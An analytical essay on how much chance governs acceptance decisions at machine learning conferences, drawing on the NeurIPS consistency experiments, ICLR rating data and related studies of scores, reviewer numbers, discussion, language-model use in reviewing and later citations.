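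Their simulation also illustrates what the label's 0.27 bits mean in practice. The simulated conference accepts 63% of the papers that belong in the top quarter by shared quality. If it accepts a quarter of all submissions, it must also accept about 12% of the rest. An acceptance therefore raises the chance that a paper belongs in the top quarter from 25% to 63%, which multiplies the odds by about 5. A rejection lowers that chance to about 12%. About one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half of submissions.

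#### Which reliability to use

These results depend on the value of *r*, and another value is possible. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in the 2014 scores into 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for some reviewers being more generous than others, and 1.27 for individual reviewers' personal opinions. They compared the committees' observed correlation of 0.55 with 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, and found the two consistent. But their model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75.

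A reliability of 0.75 would raise the information in the scores to one bit. It would also imply an accept precision of about 63%, the figure Cortes and Lawrence got when they simulated three reviewers per paper. This precision is near the top of the plausible range for 2014 and well above the range for 2021. The observed correlation between committees is the safer input because members of different committees never discussed the paper with each other. Reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and may converge, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

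Sampling error in the 2021 correlation matters less. It puts the information in the average score between roughly 0.56 and 0.71 bits.

### What publishing the scores would recover

The average score carries 0.64 bits and the label carries 0.27, nearly 60% less. If a committee has three reviewers whose errors are independent, one reviewer's score would carry about 0.28 bits, so the label is about as informative as a single review score.

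A CV loses information by listing accepted papers the same way, whether they barely cleared the acceptance threshold or scored well above it. In the model, a second committee would accept only 35% of the papers that just cleared the threshold, but 67% of those whose average score was at the boundary of the top 3%.

Spotlights and talks are a poor guide to which accepted papers reviewers liked best, because the two 2021 committees agreed on only about a tenth of their choices. Arbuzov and colleagues note that the committees would have agreed on about a quarter if they had picked the papers with the highest average scores. The scores are therefore a better guide.

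Readers can often see a paper's review scores. ICLR makes its scores public, and in 2021 NeurIPS released the reviews of accepted papers and let authors opt in to releasing those of rejected papers. Across all submissions, the average score carries 0.37 bits more information than the decision alone (0.64 versus 0.27), but much of that difference comes from distinguishing near misses from hopeless papers among the rejections. Among accepted papers, the average score adds about 0.2 bits in the model.

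These estimates assume that the label carries little information beyond the review scores. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, provides good evidence for this from ICLR. Accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 reproduced 90.65% of the 2025 decisions, whereas rejecting every paper would have reproduced about 68%. The decisions had an entropy of about 0.91 bits, and the rule's 9.35% error rate means that at most 0.45 bits of uncertainty remain once the average rating is known. The best of Wen's more complicated models, which also used only ratings, reached 91.0%.

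The remaining 9% or so of decisions are more common where reviewers' scores conflict and the average is near the cutoff. Wen's predictions for those papers were right only about half of the time. Wen also examined papers that ICLR rejected but that a model had predicted, from the text of the reviews, would be accepted. These typically had several favourable scores and one very low one, which suggests that a single strong objection can be enough to get a paper rejected. The decision may therefore carry information that the average score doesn't, such as an area chair's judgment that the objection was correct.

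*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* gives a theoretical example in which two middling scores indicate a better paper than one high and one low score, although the two pairs could have the same average. This is a reason to publish every score and not just the average. Readers who have every score can calculate the average themselves, so in principle the extra information can't leave them worse off. In practice, a busy reader may make too much of the differences between scores.

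Scores may also mean different things in different research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) finds that the same ICLR score goes with different chances of acceptance in different areas. Perhaps reviewers in some areas are more generous and area chairs correct for it, or perhaps area chairs know things about the papers that the scores don't reflect. The recorded scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, an employer who compares a 6 in one area with a 6 in another could be misled, and some of the information gained by publishing scores would be available only to people who know how each area scores.

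### Why more bits need not mean better judgment

Every figure above measures agreement, so a taste that all reviewers share counts as shared quality just as correctness does.

In Communications of the ACM, Langford described a meaningless rule that accepts a paper if its MD5 checksum, a string of digits computed from the file, ends in two binary zeros. The rule would accept about a quarter of papers. Two committees using it would always agree, so each decision would carry 0.81 bits of information about the other committee's decision, more than ten times as much as at NeurIPS, but no information about the paper's quality.

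Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a more realistic version in which papers also differ in presentation, meaning things like polished figures and fluent prose. The simulated reviewers reward presentation, and its variance is half that of quality. This made the conference more consistent, with a rerun accepting 56% of the papers accepted the first time instead of 50.5%. That raises the information one verdict carries about another from about 0.08 to 0.11 bits. But the conference also got worse at choosing good papers. It accepted 66% of those ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% on quality alone, compared with 75% when presentation had no effect. Nobody has measured how strongly presentation sways real reviewers, so the size of the effect is a guess.

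## Where the noise comes from and whether it is growing

Two reviewers may score the same paper differently because one is more generous in general, or because they hold different opinions of this paper. Cortes and Lawrence separated the two effects in the roughly 6,000 scores that NeurIPS reviewers gave in 2014. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

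*f*ᵢ is shared quality, the part of the score that paper *i*'s reviewers have in common. The offset *b*ⱼ is how generous or harsh reviewer *j* is across all papers, and *e*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of paper *i*. The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for personal opinion.

Harsh and generous reviewers therefore account for less than a tenth of the variation. Organisers can also correct for them by comparing each reviewer's scores with other reviewers' scores for the same papers, as NeurIPS chairs have done since at least 2005. Personal opinion is the bigger problem. Even after the correction, the gap between two reviewers' scores for one paper had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale of 2014, where a 5 meant "marginally below the acceptance threshold" and a 7 meant "good paper, accept".

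Cortes and Lawrence suspect that part of this gap comes from the form. Reviewers had to squeeze soundness, clarity, originality and significance into one number, and each could weigh them differently. They propose separate scores, which the committee would combine by an agreed rule. That would remove disagreement about the weights, but reviewers would still disagree about what counts as original or significant. The 2014 form also asked whether a paper might have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall scores. (The impact question allowed only two answers, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.)

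"Personal opinion" is a slightly misleading name for *e*ᵢⱼ, because it also covers mistakes, such as missing a hole in a proof.

Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and a 23% acceptance rate to see how these variances affect decisions. In the simulation, a second committee accepted 61% to 63% of the papers that the first had accepted (the reported figure varies slightly). In the real experiment, it was about 51%. The experiment had so few acceptances that the difference could be due to chance, but the simulation also left out the discussions and the area chairs, so it probably overestimated agreement.

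### Why extra reviewers help less and less

Personal opinions partly cancel out when a committee averages its scores. With *k* independent reviewers, the variance due to opinion falls from 1.27 to 1.27/*k*, and the reliability of the average is

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/*k*).

Adding a third reviewer cuts the opinion variance from 0.64 to 0.42, but adding a tenth cuts it only from 0.14 to 0.13. The next table converts this into accept precision, assuming normal distributions and a 23% acceptance rate. The middle column uses the 2014 variances, which imply a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. The last column uses a correlation of 0.29, which would make two committees of three correlate at 0.55, as the real ones did.

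| Reviewers per paper | Accept precision if two reviewers correlate at 0.50 | Accept precision if they correlate at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 36% |
| 2 | 57% | 44% |
| 3 | 62% | 49% |
| 4 | 67% | 53% |
| 6 | 72% | 59% |
| 10 | 78% | 67% |

The last column is more realistic because it comes from committees that never spoke to each other. Doubling the number of reviewers per paper from three to six would lead a second committee to agree with about ten more of every hundred acceptances, but a conference with 20,000 submissions would need another 60,000 reviews. Even with ten reviewers per paper, a second committee would reject a third of the accepted papers.

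Huang finds a similar result in a model of ICLR, where going from two reviewers to four lowers disagreement between committees by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the year. All of these estimates assume that the additional reviewers are as good as the existing ones, but a conference that already struggles to recruit may not find reviewers that good.

### Papers close to the threshold

The randomness of decisions depends on how many papers are close to the acceptance threshold as well as on how much reviewers disagree.

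At ICLR 2025, about 60% of ratings were a 5 or a 6, the scores just below and just above the acceptance threshold. Huang estimates that 30% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2021 were within a quarter of a point of the threshold. When so many papers are this close, replacing one reviewer with an equally competent one will often reverse the decision.

Close calls don't explain all of the disagreement between committees. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers, about one in eight of those disputed, on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Someone who read only one committee's reviews would have had no reason to think the paper was controversial.

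#### Coarse scales and ties

A scale with few levels makes the crowding worse. ICLR 2027 replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, from 1 to 4, and most papers in the public ratings of 6 November 2026 had exactly three reviews. Three ratings on this scale can produce only ten different averages. Of the 36,469 papers with three reviews, 8,557 had an average of 2.33, usually from two 2s and a 3.

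In a simulation of that conference by Arbuzov and colleagues, 17% of papers had an average above 2.33 and 21% had exactly that average. A conference that accepts 32% of papers has to take all of the first group and about 15 of every 21 papers in the second. Average scores can't be used to choose among the tied papers, so the simulation chooses at random. Real area chairs should do better because they can read the reviews, but the decision now depends much more on them.

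The rounding would lead to wrong decisions even if reviewers made no errors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated perfect reviewers who had to use the four levels, and the accepted list contained only 77.5% of the papers that belonged on it.

ICLR also used four levels in 2020. Huang found that 23.7% of papers that year received the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. Reviewers with fewer scores to choose from will pick the same one more often, even if they don't agree more about the papers. Huang also rounded the 2021 ratings, which used a ten-point scale, to the four levels of 2020. This reduced the precision of the estimate of how much reviewers had in common by about two-fifths.

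#### The number of places

A conference that runs out of room must reject papers that its reviewers consider good enough. Some authors suspected NeurIPS of doing this in 2025. The NeurIPS chairs deny it, saying they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, so space played a "negligible role". Only the organisers can check this, but their account contains no good evidence against it. They also note that the acceptance rate was on par with previous years. Perhaps area chairs have a customary rate in mind, which would limit acceptances much as a lack of space would.

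Accepting more papers would make each acceptance more repeatable. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, also accepting the 2021 papers that area chairs had marked as possible acceptances would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4%. The other committee would then have rejected 43% of accepted papers instead of 51%. That gain would come from the higher rate itself, since agreement between the committees would have exceeded chance by no more than before.

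#### Area chairs and late reversals

Area chairs also add some noise, because two of them can read the same reviews and reach different conclusions. Huang's main simulation leaves this out and accepts every paper whose predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%. When Huang instead drew each decision at random according to that chance, disagreement between committees rose from 21.9% to 25.7%. The increase probably overstates the area chairs' contribution, since an area chair may depart from the scores for good reasons that a second area chair would share.

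Some of these reasons emerge late. In 2025, some NeurIPS authors complained that area chairs had raised new problems after the authors' reply, when they had no chance to answer. The chairs responded that giving authors a fair chance to reply would add weeks to the schedule. An area chair may catch an error that every reviewer missed, or may misread the paper when the authors can no longer object.

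NeurIPS also reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of their authors had used language models when reviewing after agreeing not to. A different committee would have had to make the same rejections, so they aren't noise. But they weren't based on the quality of the papers, which is one more reason not to read much into a rejection.

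### What discussion changes

At ICLR 2025, among papers that weren't withdrawn, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings during the reply and discussion period and lowered 1.5%. Most of the reviewers who changed their ratings had been less favourable than their colleagues. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above.

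A single low rating can matter a great deal. ICLR accepted 53% of papers when one reviewer was at least two points below all the others and then raised the rating. It accepted 19% when that reviewer kept the low rating. The records don't show whether the higher rating helped the paper get in or whether the reviewer raised it once acceptance looked settled.

By the end of discussion, reviewers of the same paper agreed much more, with the correlation between two reviewers' ratings rising from 0.15 to 0.33. But in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, discussion raised the correlation between separate committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. If reviewers had been converging on the truth about the paper, the committees should have moved closer together too. The most natural explanation is that each committee reaches its own consensus, which another committee wouldn't share.

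This explanation is uncertain because NeurIPS and ICLR are different conferences, and because authors' uneven replies to the two committees would have pushed the final scores apart. Still, it fits what the NeurIPS chairs describe from 2025, when some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors and then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

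Arbuzov and colleagues also tested how much agreement could rise if reviewers learned nothing. They simulated first-round ratings for ICLR 2025, then changed each one the way a real reviewer in a similar position had, regardless of the paper's quality. These changes alone raised the correlation between reviewers' ratings from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase. The share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. I wouldn't read that fall as evidence that real discussions do harm, because changes that ignore quality were unlikely to improve the selection. But the simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while the selection gets worse.

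### Differences between research areas

ICLR area chairs compare papers from many subjects on one scale, although different groups of reviewers scored them. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 in 219 topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%.

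That eightfold difference overstates the usual gap between topics because it compares the extremes of a long list and pools years in which the same score led to acceptance at different rates. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points. Luck could produce much of this, because two topics with 100 papers each and identical true rates of 50% would typically differ by nearly 5 points. Better evidence comes from a test that found that knowing the topic improves predictions of acceptance even when the score and year are known. A result that strong would arise by chance only two or three times in a hundred. The topic probably does have a real effect, but a modest one for most pairs of topics.

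Nobody has established why some topics have higher acceptance thresholds than others. Stricter reviewing by people who know a subject better doesn't seem to explain it, because the topics with higher thresholds don't have more confident reviewers. Weaker papers in fast-growing areas don't seem to explain it either, because growth in submissions had almost no relation to changes in acceptance rates.

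Most of this effect, if it is an error at all, is bias. A second committee for a paper on graph neural networks would come from the same group of reviewers and probably share their habits. The effect becomes noise only when a paper falls between two subjects and the decision depends on which group the matching system happens to assign it to.

### Has ICLR become more random?

Submissions to the big conferences have grown enormously, and many researchers believe this has made decisions more random. The two NeurIPS experiments can't show whether it has. Two studies from late 2026 use ICLR's public ratings instead, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

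#### Final ratings show no clear trend

Huang studied 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2025. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the paper. The model assumes that each reviewer has an underlying opinion, which the form rounds to one of the available scores. It estimates the rounding points separately for each year because ICLR kept changing its scale.
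2. Use real decisions to estimate how the average score, and the spread of scores around it, affect a paper's chance of acceptance.
3. Draw two new sets of reviewers for each paper, apply the same decision rule to both and count how often the outcomes differ.

Differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation, depending on the year. With the number of reviewers ICLR used, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers that received a decision.

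Huang then checked the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 26.6% of decided papers. The model gave 24.0% with three reviewers per committee, which is within the margin of error, and 21.9% with four, which is too low. NeurIPS probably had four, so the model somewhat overstates how consistent committees are. The check clearly rules out a model with far less noise, but one in which reviewers are about twice as noisy still passes. Huang's figures are therefore best read as a rough lower estimate.

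Over the nine years, disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be due to chance. With the committee size held at two reviewers, the rise was 0.62 points a year and statistically significant. But authors withdrew more and more papers, mostly ones with low scores that any committee would have rejected. Removing these easy cases raised the disagreement rate among the remaining papers. When Huang put the withdrawn papers back in, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year and was no longer significant.

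Huang fairly concludes that there is no robust trend, although nine data points can't rule one out. The test would reliably detect only a rise of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, so it could easily have missed an increase of four or five points since 2017.

#### First-round ratings show a decline

Arbuzov and colleagues applied a model much like Huang's to ICLR 2023 to 2027. They used the ratings that reviewers gave before, or soon after, the discussion began. In the table, a "reading" is a reviewer's underlying opinion before it is rounded to a score on the form.

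| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Levels on the scale | Estimated correlation between two readings | Simulated risk of rejection for a top-tenth paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 6 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 6 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 6 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 6 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4 | 0.19 | 25% |

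The first three columns of numbers are facts about the conference. The correlations are model estimates, and they fall from 2023 to 2027 by much more than their margins of error. The last column comes from a simulation in which ICLR accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round rating and breaks ties at random. "Top-tenth" means the top tenth by shared quality. Nobody counted the excellent papers that ICLR actually rejected, and ICLR had not yet made its 2027 decisions.

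The obvious suspicion is that overworked reviewers have become careless. The ratings from 2023 to 2025, when the scale and the form stayed the same, don't support it. The variance between reviewers of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. What shrank was the variance between papers, from 0.73 to 0.49. The correlation between two ratings is the second quantity divided by the sum of both, so it fell from 0.73/3.00, or 0.24, to 0.49/2.54, or 0.19. (These are slightly lower than the figures in the table because they use the rounded ratings.)

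Reviewers disagreed about as much as before, but papers differed less from one another in their ratings. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and 5s became more common. Growth may have brought in mostly middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high ratings or begun to use language models. Arbuzov and colleagues cite research in which ratings from reviews written entirely by such models were bunched together. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

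#### How much of the 2027 jump is noise

Most of the rise in rejection risk from 13% to 25% has little to do with reviewers' disagreement. The risk rose by 4 points from 2023 to 2026. The other 8 points came in a single year, when ICLR also switched to the four-level scale and reviews per paper fell from 3.90 to 3.09.

Arbuzov and colleagues separated these changes by starting with the 2026 conference and altering one thing at a time:

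| Simulated conference | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Risk of rejection for a top-tenth paper |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 63.8% | 17.3% |
| With the weaker agreement of 2027 | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| And fewer reviews per paper | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| And the four-level scale | 58.4% | 25.3% |

Weaker agreement between reviewers accounts for about one point of the 8-point rise. Fewer reviews and the coarser scale account for similar shares of the rest, though the exact split depends on which change is counted first. ICLR could easily reverse the change of scale. The drop in reviews may be smaller than it looks, since the ratings date from 6 November and some reviews could have arrived later.

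Giving every 2027 paper as many reviews as papers got in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews. Assuming three hours per review, that would add roughly fifty working years to the 188 that the first round already took. The share of accepted papers that belong on the list would rise from 58.5% to 60.8%.

#### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree wherever they use the same data. Huang estimates that differences between papers account for 43%, 41% and 43% of the variation in final ratings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the fits by Arbuzov and colleagues give almost identical figures. Neither found a trend in final ratings. The decline appears only in first-round ratings, and discussion then hides it by bringing the ratings from each paper's reviewers closer together.

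First-round ratings seem to be a better guide than final ratings to what a second committee would do. At ICLR 2023, two final ratings of the same paper correlated at 0.43, so the averages of two independent four-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. The first-round correlation of 0.27 gives an estimate of about 0.60. In the NeurIPS experiment two years earlier, the committees' ratings correlated at 0.59 after discussion, which is closer to the first-round estimate. This is a rough test that compares two different conferences.

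By the same calculation, the ratings of two three-person committees at ICLR 2027 would correlate at only about 0.42. I think chance probably plays a larger role in ICLR decisions than it used to, mainly because of the new scale and the thinner reviewing in 2027. How much larger is much less certain, because area chairs and authors' replies also affect decisions after the first ratings, and ICLR has never sent the same papers to two committees.

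### Reviewers who use language models

Language models are another possible source of noise, and ICML tested rules on their use in 2026. Kim and colleagues started with 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to let reviewers use a model for limited purposes, such as understanding the paper or polishing a review. They randomly assigned 1,686 of them to a rule that banned all use of language models in reviewing.

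ICML's ban on using language models to write reviews made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed a model.

A second comparison used reviewers who had been randomly assigned to either the ban or the permissive rule. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

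These are good experiments, but they tested the effect of the rules, not of the language models themselves. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. The true share may be higher, because the organisers didn't survey people they had already caught. Among reviewers under the permissive rule, 36.5% reported at least one use that it prohibited. Software for detecting machine-written text classified 48% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive rule. Such software makes mistakes, but the difference suggests that the ban changed behaviour, though much less than intended. If language models affect scores, the trial would therefore have underestimated the effect.

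The trial also provides little evidence about noise, because it compared averages. Suppose using a model made half of the reviewers a point harsher and the other half a point more generous. The average score wouldn't change, but reviewers would disagree more, and more decisions would depend on who reviewed the paper. The spread of papers' average scores was nearly the same under both rules, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely but doesn't rule one out, because that spread reflects both real differences between papers and disagreement between reviewers.

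It would be more useful to compare how closely two reviewers of the same paper agree under each rule. But if many reviewers consult the same model, they may agree more because they have all been influenced by its output. That would reduce noise, but any mistake the model tends to make would become a bias, and a second committee using the same model would repeat it.

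## Whether acceptance predicts a paper's correctness or influence

Comparing reviewers with each other can't show whether they pick the right papers, because they can share the same mistaken tastes. Testing that requires a measure from outside the review process. Researchers have mostly used citations, because they are easy to count. Some have instead asked authors which of their own papers are better, or searched published papers for mistakes.

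### NeurIPS 2014 papers seven years later

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' ratings of NeurIPS 2014 submissions with the papers' citation counts on Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. A few papers had thousands of citations and most had far fewer, so Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of one plus the citation count to keep those few from dominating the result.

| Papers | Reviewers' rating | Correlation with log citations | Standard error |
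|---|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Overall quality score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 680 rejected | Overall quality score | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Their verdict that the process spotted poor papers but not good ones rests on the first and last rows.

Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence, which isn't meant to measure merit. The two committees' confidence ratings for the same paper correlated at 0.39, so confidence must partly reflect the paper and not just the reviewer's temperament. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that it reflects clarity, since reviewers feel surer about a paper they can follow and later readers are more likely to use it. Topic popularity could also explain the result, because a popular topic has more expert reviewers and more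 researchers who might cite the paper.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

The difference between 0.05 and 0.22 is less damning than it looks, because a correlation shrinks when the data cover only part of the range (range restriction).

Suppose that scores correlate with log citations at 0.30 across all submissions, and that a conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. The accepted papers' scores are close together, with a standard deviation only 0.49 times that of all submissions. Everything else that affects citations, such as the topic or the authors' fame, varies about as much as before. Scores therefore explain less of the difference in citations between one accepted paper and another. If both quantities follow bell curves, the correlation within the selected group is

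*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation across all submissions and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With *r* = 0.30 and *u* = 0.49, the result is 0.15. The rejected papers cover more of the range (*u* = 0.73), so their correlation falls only to 0.22.

If reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well, range restriction would produce correlations of 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The actual correlations were 0.05 and 0.22. This gap is about 0.10 wider than predicted, a difference that would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Reviewers may well be worse at judging strong papers, but the 2014 data are weak evidence for it.

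This calculation assumes that scores alone decide acceptance and that the 584 rejected papers Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find resemble the 680 they found. The missing papers probably had low scores and few citations. If so, the correlation among all rejected papers was higher than 0.22, which would somewhat strengthen the case against reviewers.

Range restriction also distorts comparisons between the ratings. The committees selected papers largely on the quality score and not on confidence, so selection shrank the quality score's correlation most. Correcting for the restriction raises that correlation from 0.05 to about 0.10, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.3, so confidence may not be the better predictor.

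### Scores and citations at later conferences

Larger samples show a weak relation among accepted papers too. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations between average scores and log citations per month for accepted papers with at least one citation. They range from 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and from 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. Each NeurIPS figure comes from more than 2,000 papers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2014 result is compatible with the NeurIPS figures. Correcting for the narrower range of scores among accepted papers gives correlations of about 0.3 for ICLR and a little under 0.2 for NeurIPS.

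Among rejected papers, those with higher review scores also tend to be cited more. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang selected the rejected papers with the highest average scores each year, equal in number to 10% of that year's acceptances. After two years, they ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. When the selection was equal to 1% of acceptances, the advantage was 10.7 points. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found the same tendency in earlier ICLR data. However, Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and nobody knows how the others would change the result.

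A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 across all submissions is therefore a reasonable estimate. At 0.3, if a conference accepts the top quarter by score, an accepted paper has about a 17% chance of being among the most-cited tenth of submissions, compared with about 7.5% for a rejected paper. Acceptance roughly doubles the odds that a paper is in this most-cited group, but it raises the odds that a paper belongs in the top quarter by shared quality by a factor of about 5. More than half of the most-cited tenth would be rejected papers, partly because the conference rejects three times as many papers as it accepts.

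*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 for 16 months. Twenty-two of them received more than 150 citations, and ICML had accepted 15 of those, though 22 papers is a small sample. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was accepted only as a poster, and its final review score of 5 was lower than those of its authors' other submissions.

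Before the reviews, Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them. Among accepted papers, authors' favourites averaged 27.4 citations and their least favourites 13.8. Each author's highest-scored and lowest-scored accepted papers averaged 25.6 and 17.6. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. That may be right, but one significant result and one insignificant result don't establish a difference between authors' rankings and reviewers' scores. The gap was small among the 22 highly cited papers, of which 17 were at least one author's favourite and 14 were at least one author's highest-scored paper in the first round. Authors may also promote their favourites more. Su and colleagues checked for self-citations and early preprints, but that wouldn't catch an author who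 gave more talks about one paper.

### The citations that acceptance brings

Citations are also a biased measure, because acceptance itself can attract them. A conference gives a paper an audience and a mark of approval, so accepted papers could receive more citations than rejected ones even if the committee had chosen them at random.

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared review scores with citation rates for ICLR 2020 submissions. The rank correlation was 0.46 across all submissions but much lower within groups. It was 0.17 for accepted posters, 0.22 for rejected and withdrawn papers, and about zero for spotlights and talks, though there were only 155 of those. Tran and colleagues conclude that exposure at the conference explains most of the overall correlation.

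Range restriction must also explain some of the drop. If acceptance had no effect on citations, a correlation of 0.46 should shrink to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. The real figures are lower, so accepted papers do seem to get more citations than their scores predict. Exposure is a likely reason. But area chairs who could recognise the better of two papers with equal scores would produce the same effect, and the extra citations would then be evidence of the committee's good judgement.

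Comparing papers just above and just below the acceptance threshold would help to separate these explanations, since such papers should be similar in quality. No such study of a machine learning conference appears to exist. The closest is *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), which collected 10,416 ICLR papers with scores near the threshold but compared groups of authors rather than accepted and rejected papers. Even within this narrow range of scores, the chance of acceptance rose from 12% at the bottom to 86% at the top, so simply comparing citations of accepted and rejected papers would still mix the effect of acceptance with differences in quality.

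Their results give a reason to treat citations with caution. Among papers with equal review scores, those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution received fewer citations, whether they were accepted or rejected. Reviewers may have missed real differences in quality, or famous institutions may attract citations whatever they publish.

Accepting papers at random would be an even cleaner test. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that no one can run such a trial, and that authors make conferences harder to compare by sending less promising papers to less competitive ones. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment came close by identifying 43 papers on which two committees disagreed, but the conference accepted all of them, so there was no rejected group to follow.

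The size of the boost is uncertain. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared papers at general machine learning conferences with papers from the same year at conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, matching each paper with the three most similar in content. The papers at general conferences received about 75% more citations. From a separate analysis of 4,015 authors who publish in both places, the paper concluded that the venue, not the authors, is responsible for the difference. But two papers on the same subject can differ in quality, and authors may send their best work to the bigger conference. The 75% figure also compares two kinds of conference, so it doesn't measure how many citations a paper loses by being rejected.

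### What happens to rejected papers

NeurIPS rejected 1,264 papers in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence searched for later papers with similar titles and an author in common, and found 680:

| Where the paper ended up | Papers |
|---|---|
| Another conference or journal, or a later NeurIPS | 427 |
| Only on arXiv, a public server for preprints | 177 |
| Elsewhere online, with no sign of publication | 76 |
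| Not found | 584 |

At least a third of the rejected papers found another venue. The most common were AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, with 72, and AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, with 57. ICML accepted 33, and NeurIPS itself later accepted 15. The real number is probably higher, because the search may have missed papers whose titles had changed too much.

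One rejected paper had more citations by 2021 than all but two of the 414 accepted papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026) lists a more recent case, MMBench, a test for AI models that interpret images. It was initially rejected with an average reviewer score of 5.25 and later collected 1,618 citations. But with three rejected papers for every accepted one, some rejected papers would become highly cited even if reviewers were fairly good judges. The papers may also have improved between rejection and publication. *ReviewGuard* cautions that later citations don't prove the original reviews were wrong.

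Rejected papers are often accepted later, and a CV doesn't show whether a paper was accepted on its first submission or its fourth. Tran and colleagues found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline had higher scores and acceptance rates. They think other conferences had probably rejected many of these papers. Revision may have improved them, or authors may have stopped resubmitting the weaker ones.

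Those abandoned papers are hard to study. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched 77.1% of 36,113 ICLR submissions to a citation record, and most of the unmatched papers were rejected and never posted on arXiv. If reviewers were right to reject those papers, citation studies underestimate how well reviewers judge submissions.

### Whether a single order of merit exists

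A survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors raises doubts about an assumption behind all of this, that papers have a true order of quality that a perfect committee could discover. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors at the time of submission to rank their own papers by scientific contribution (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*). When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time.

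Authors are biased in favor of their own papers, giving them a median 70% chance of acceptance even though they had been told in the survey that the recent rate was about 21%. But this bias shouldn't affect how an author ranks two of their own papers. Co-authors, who know their joint papers better than any reviewer, also disagreed with each other about which was better roughly a third of the time.

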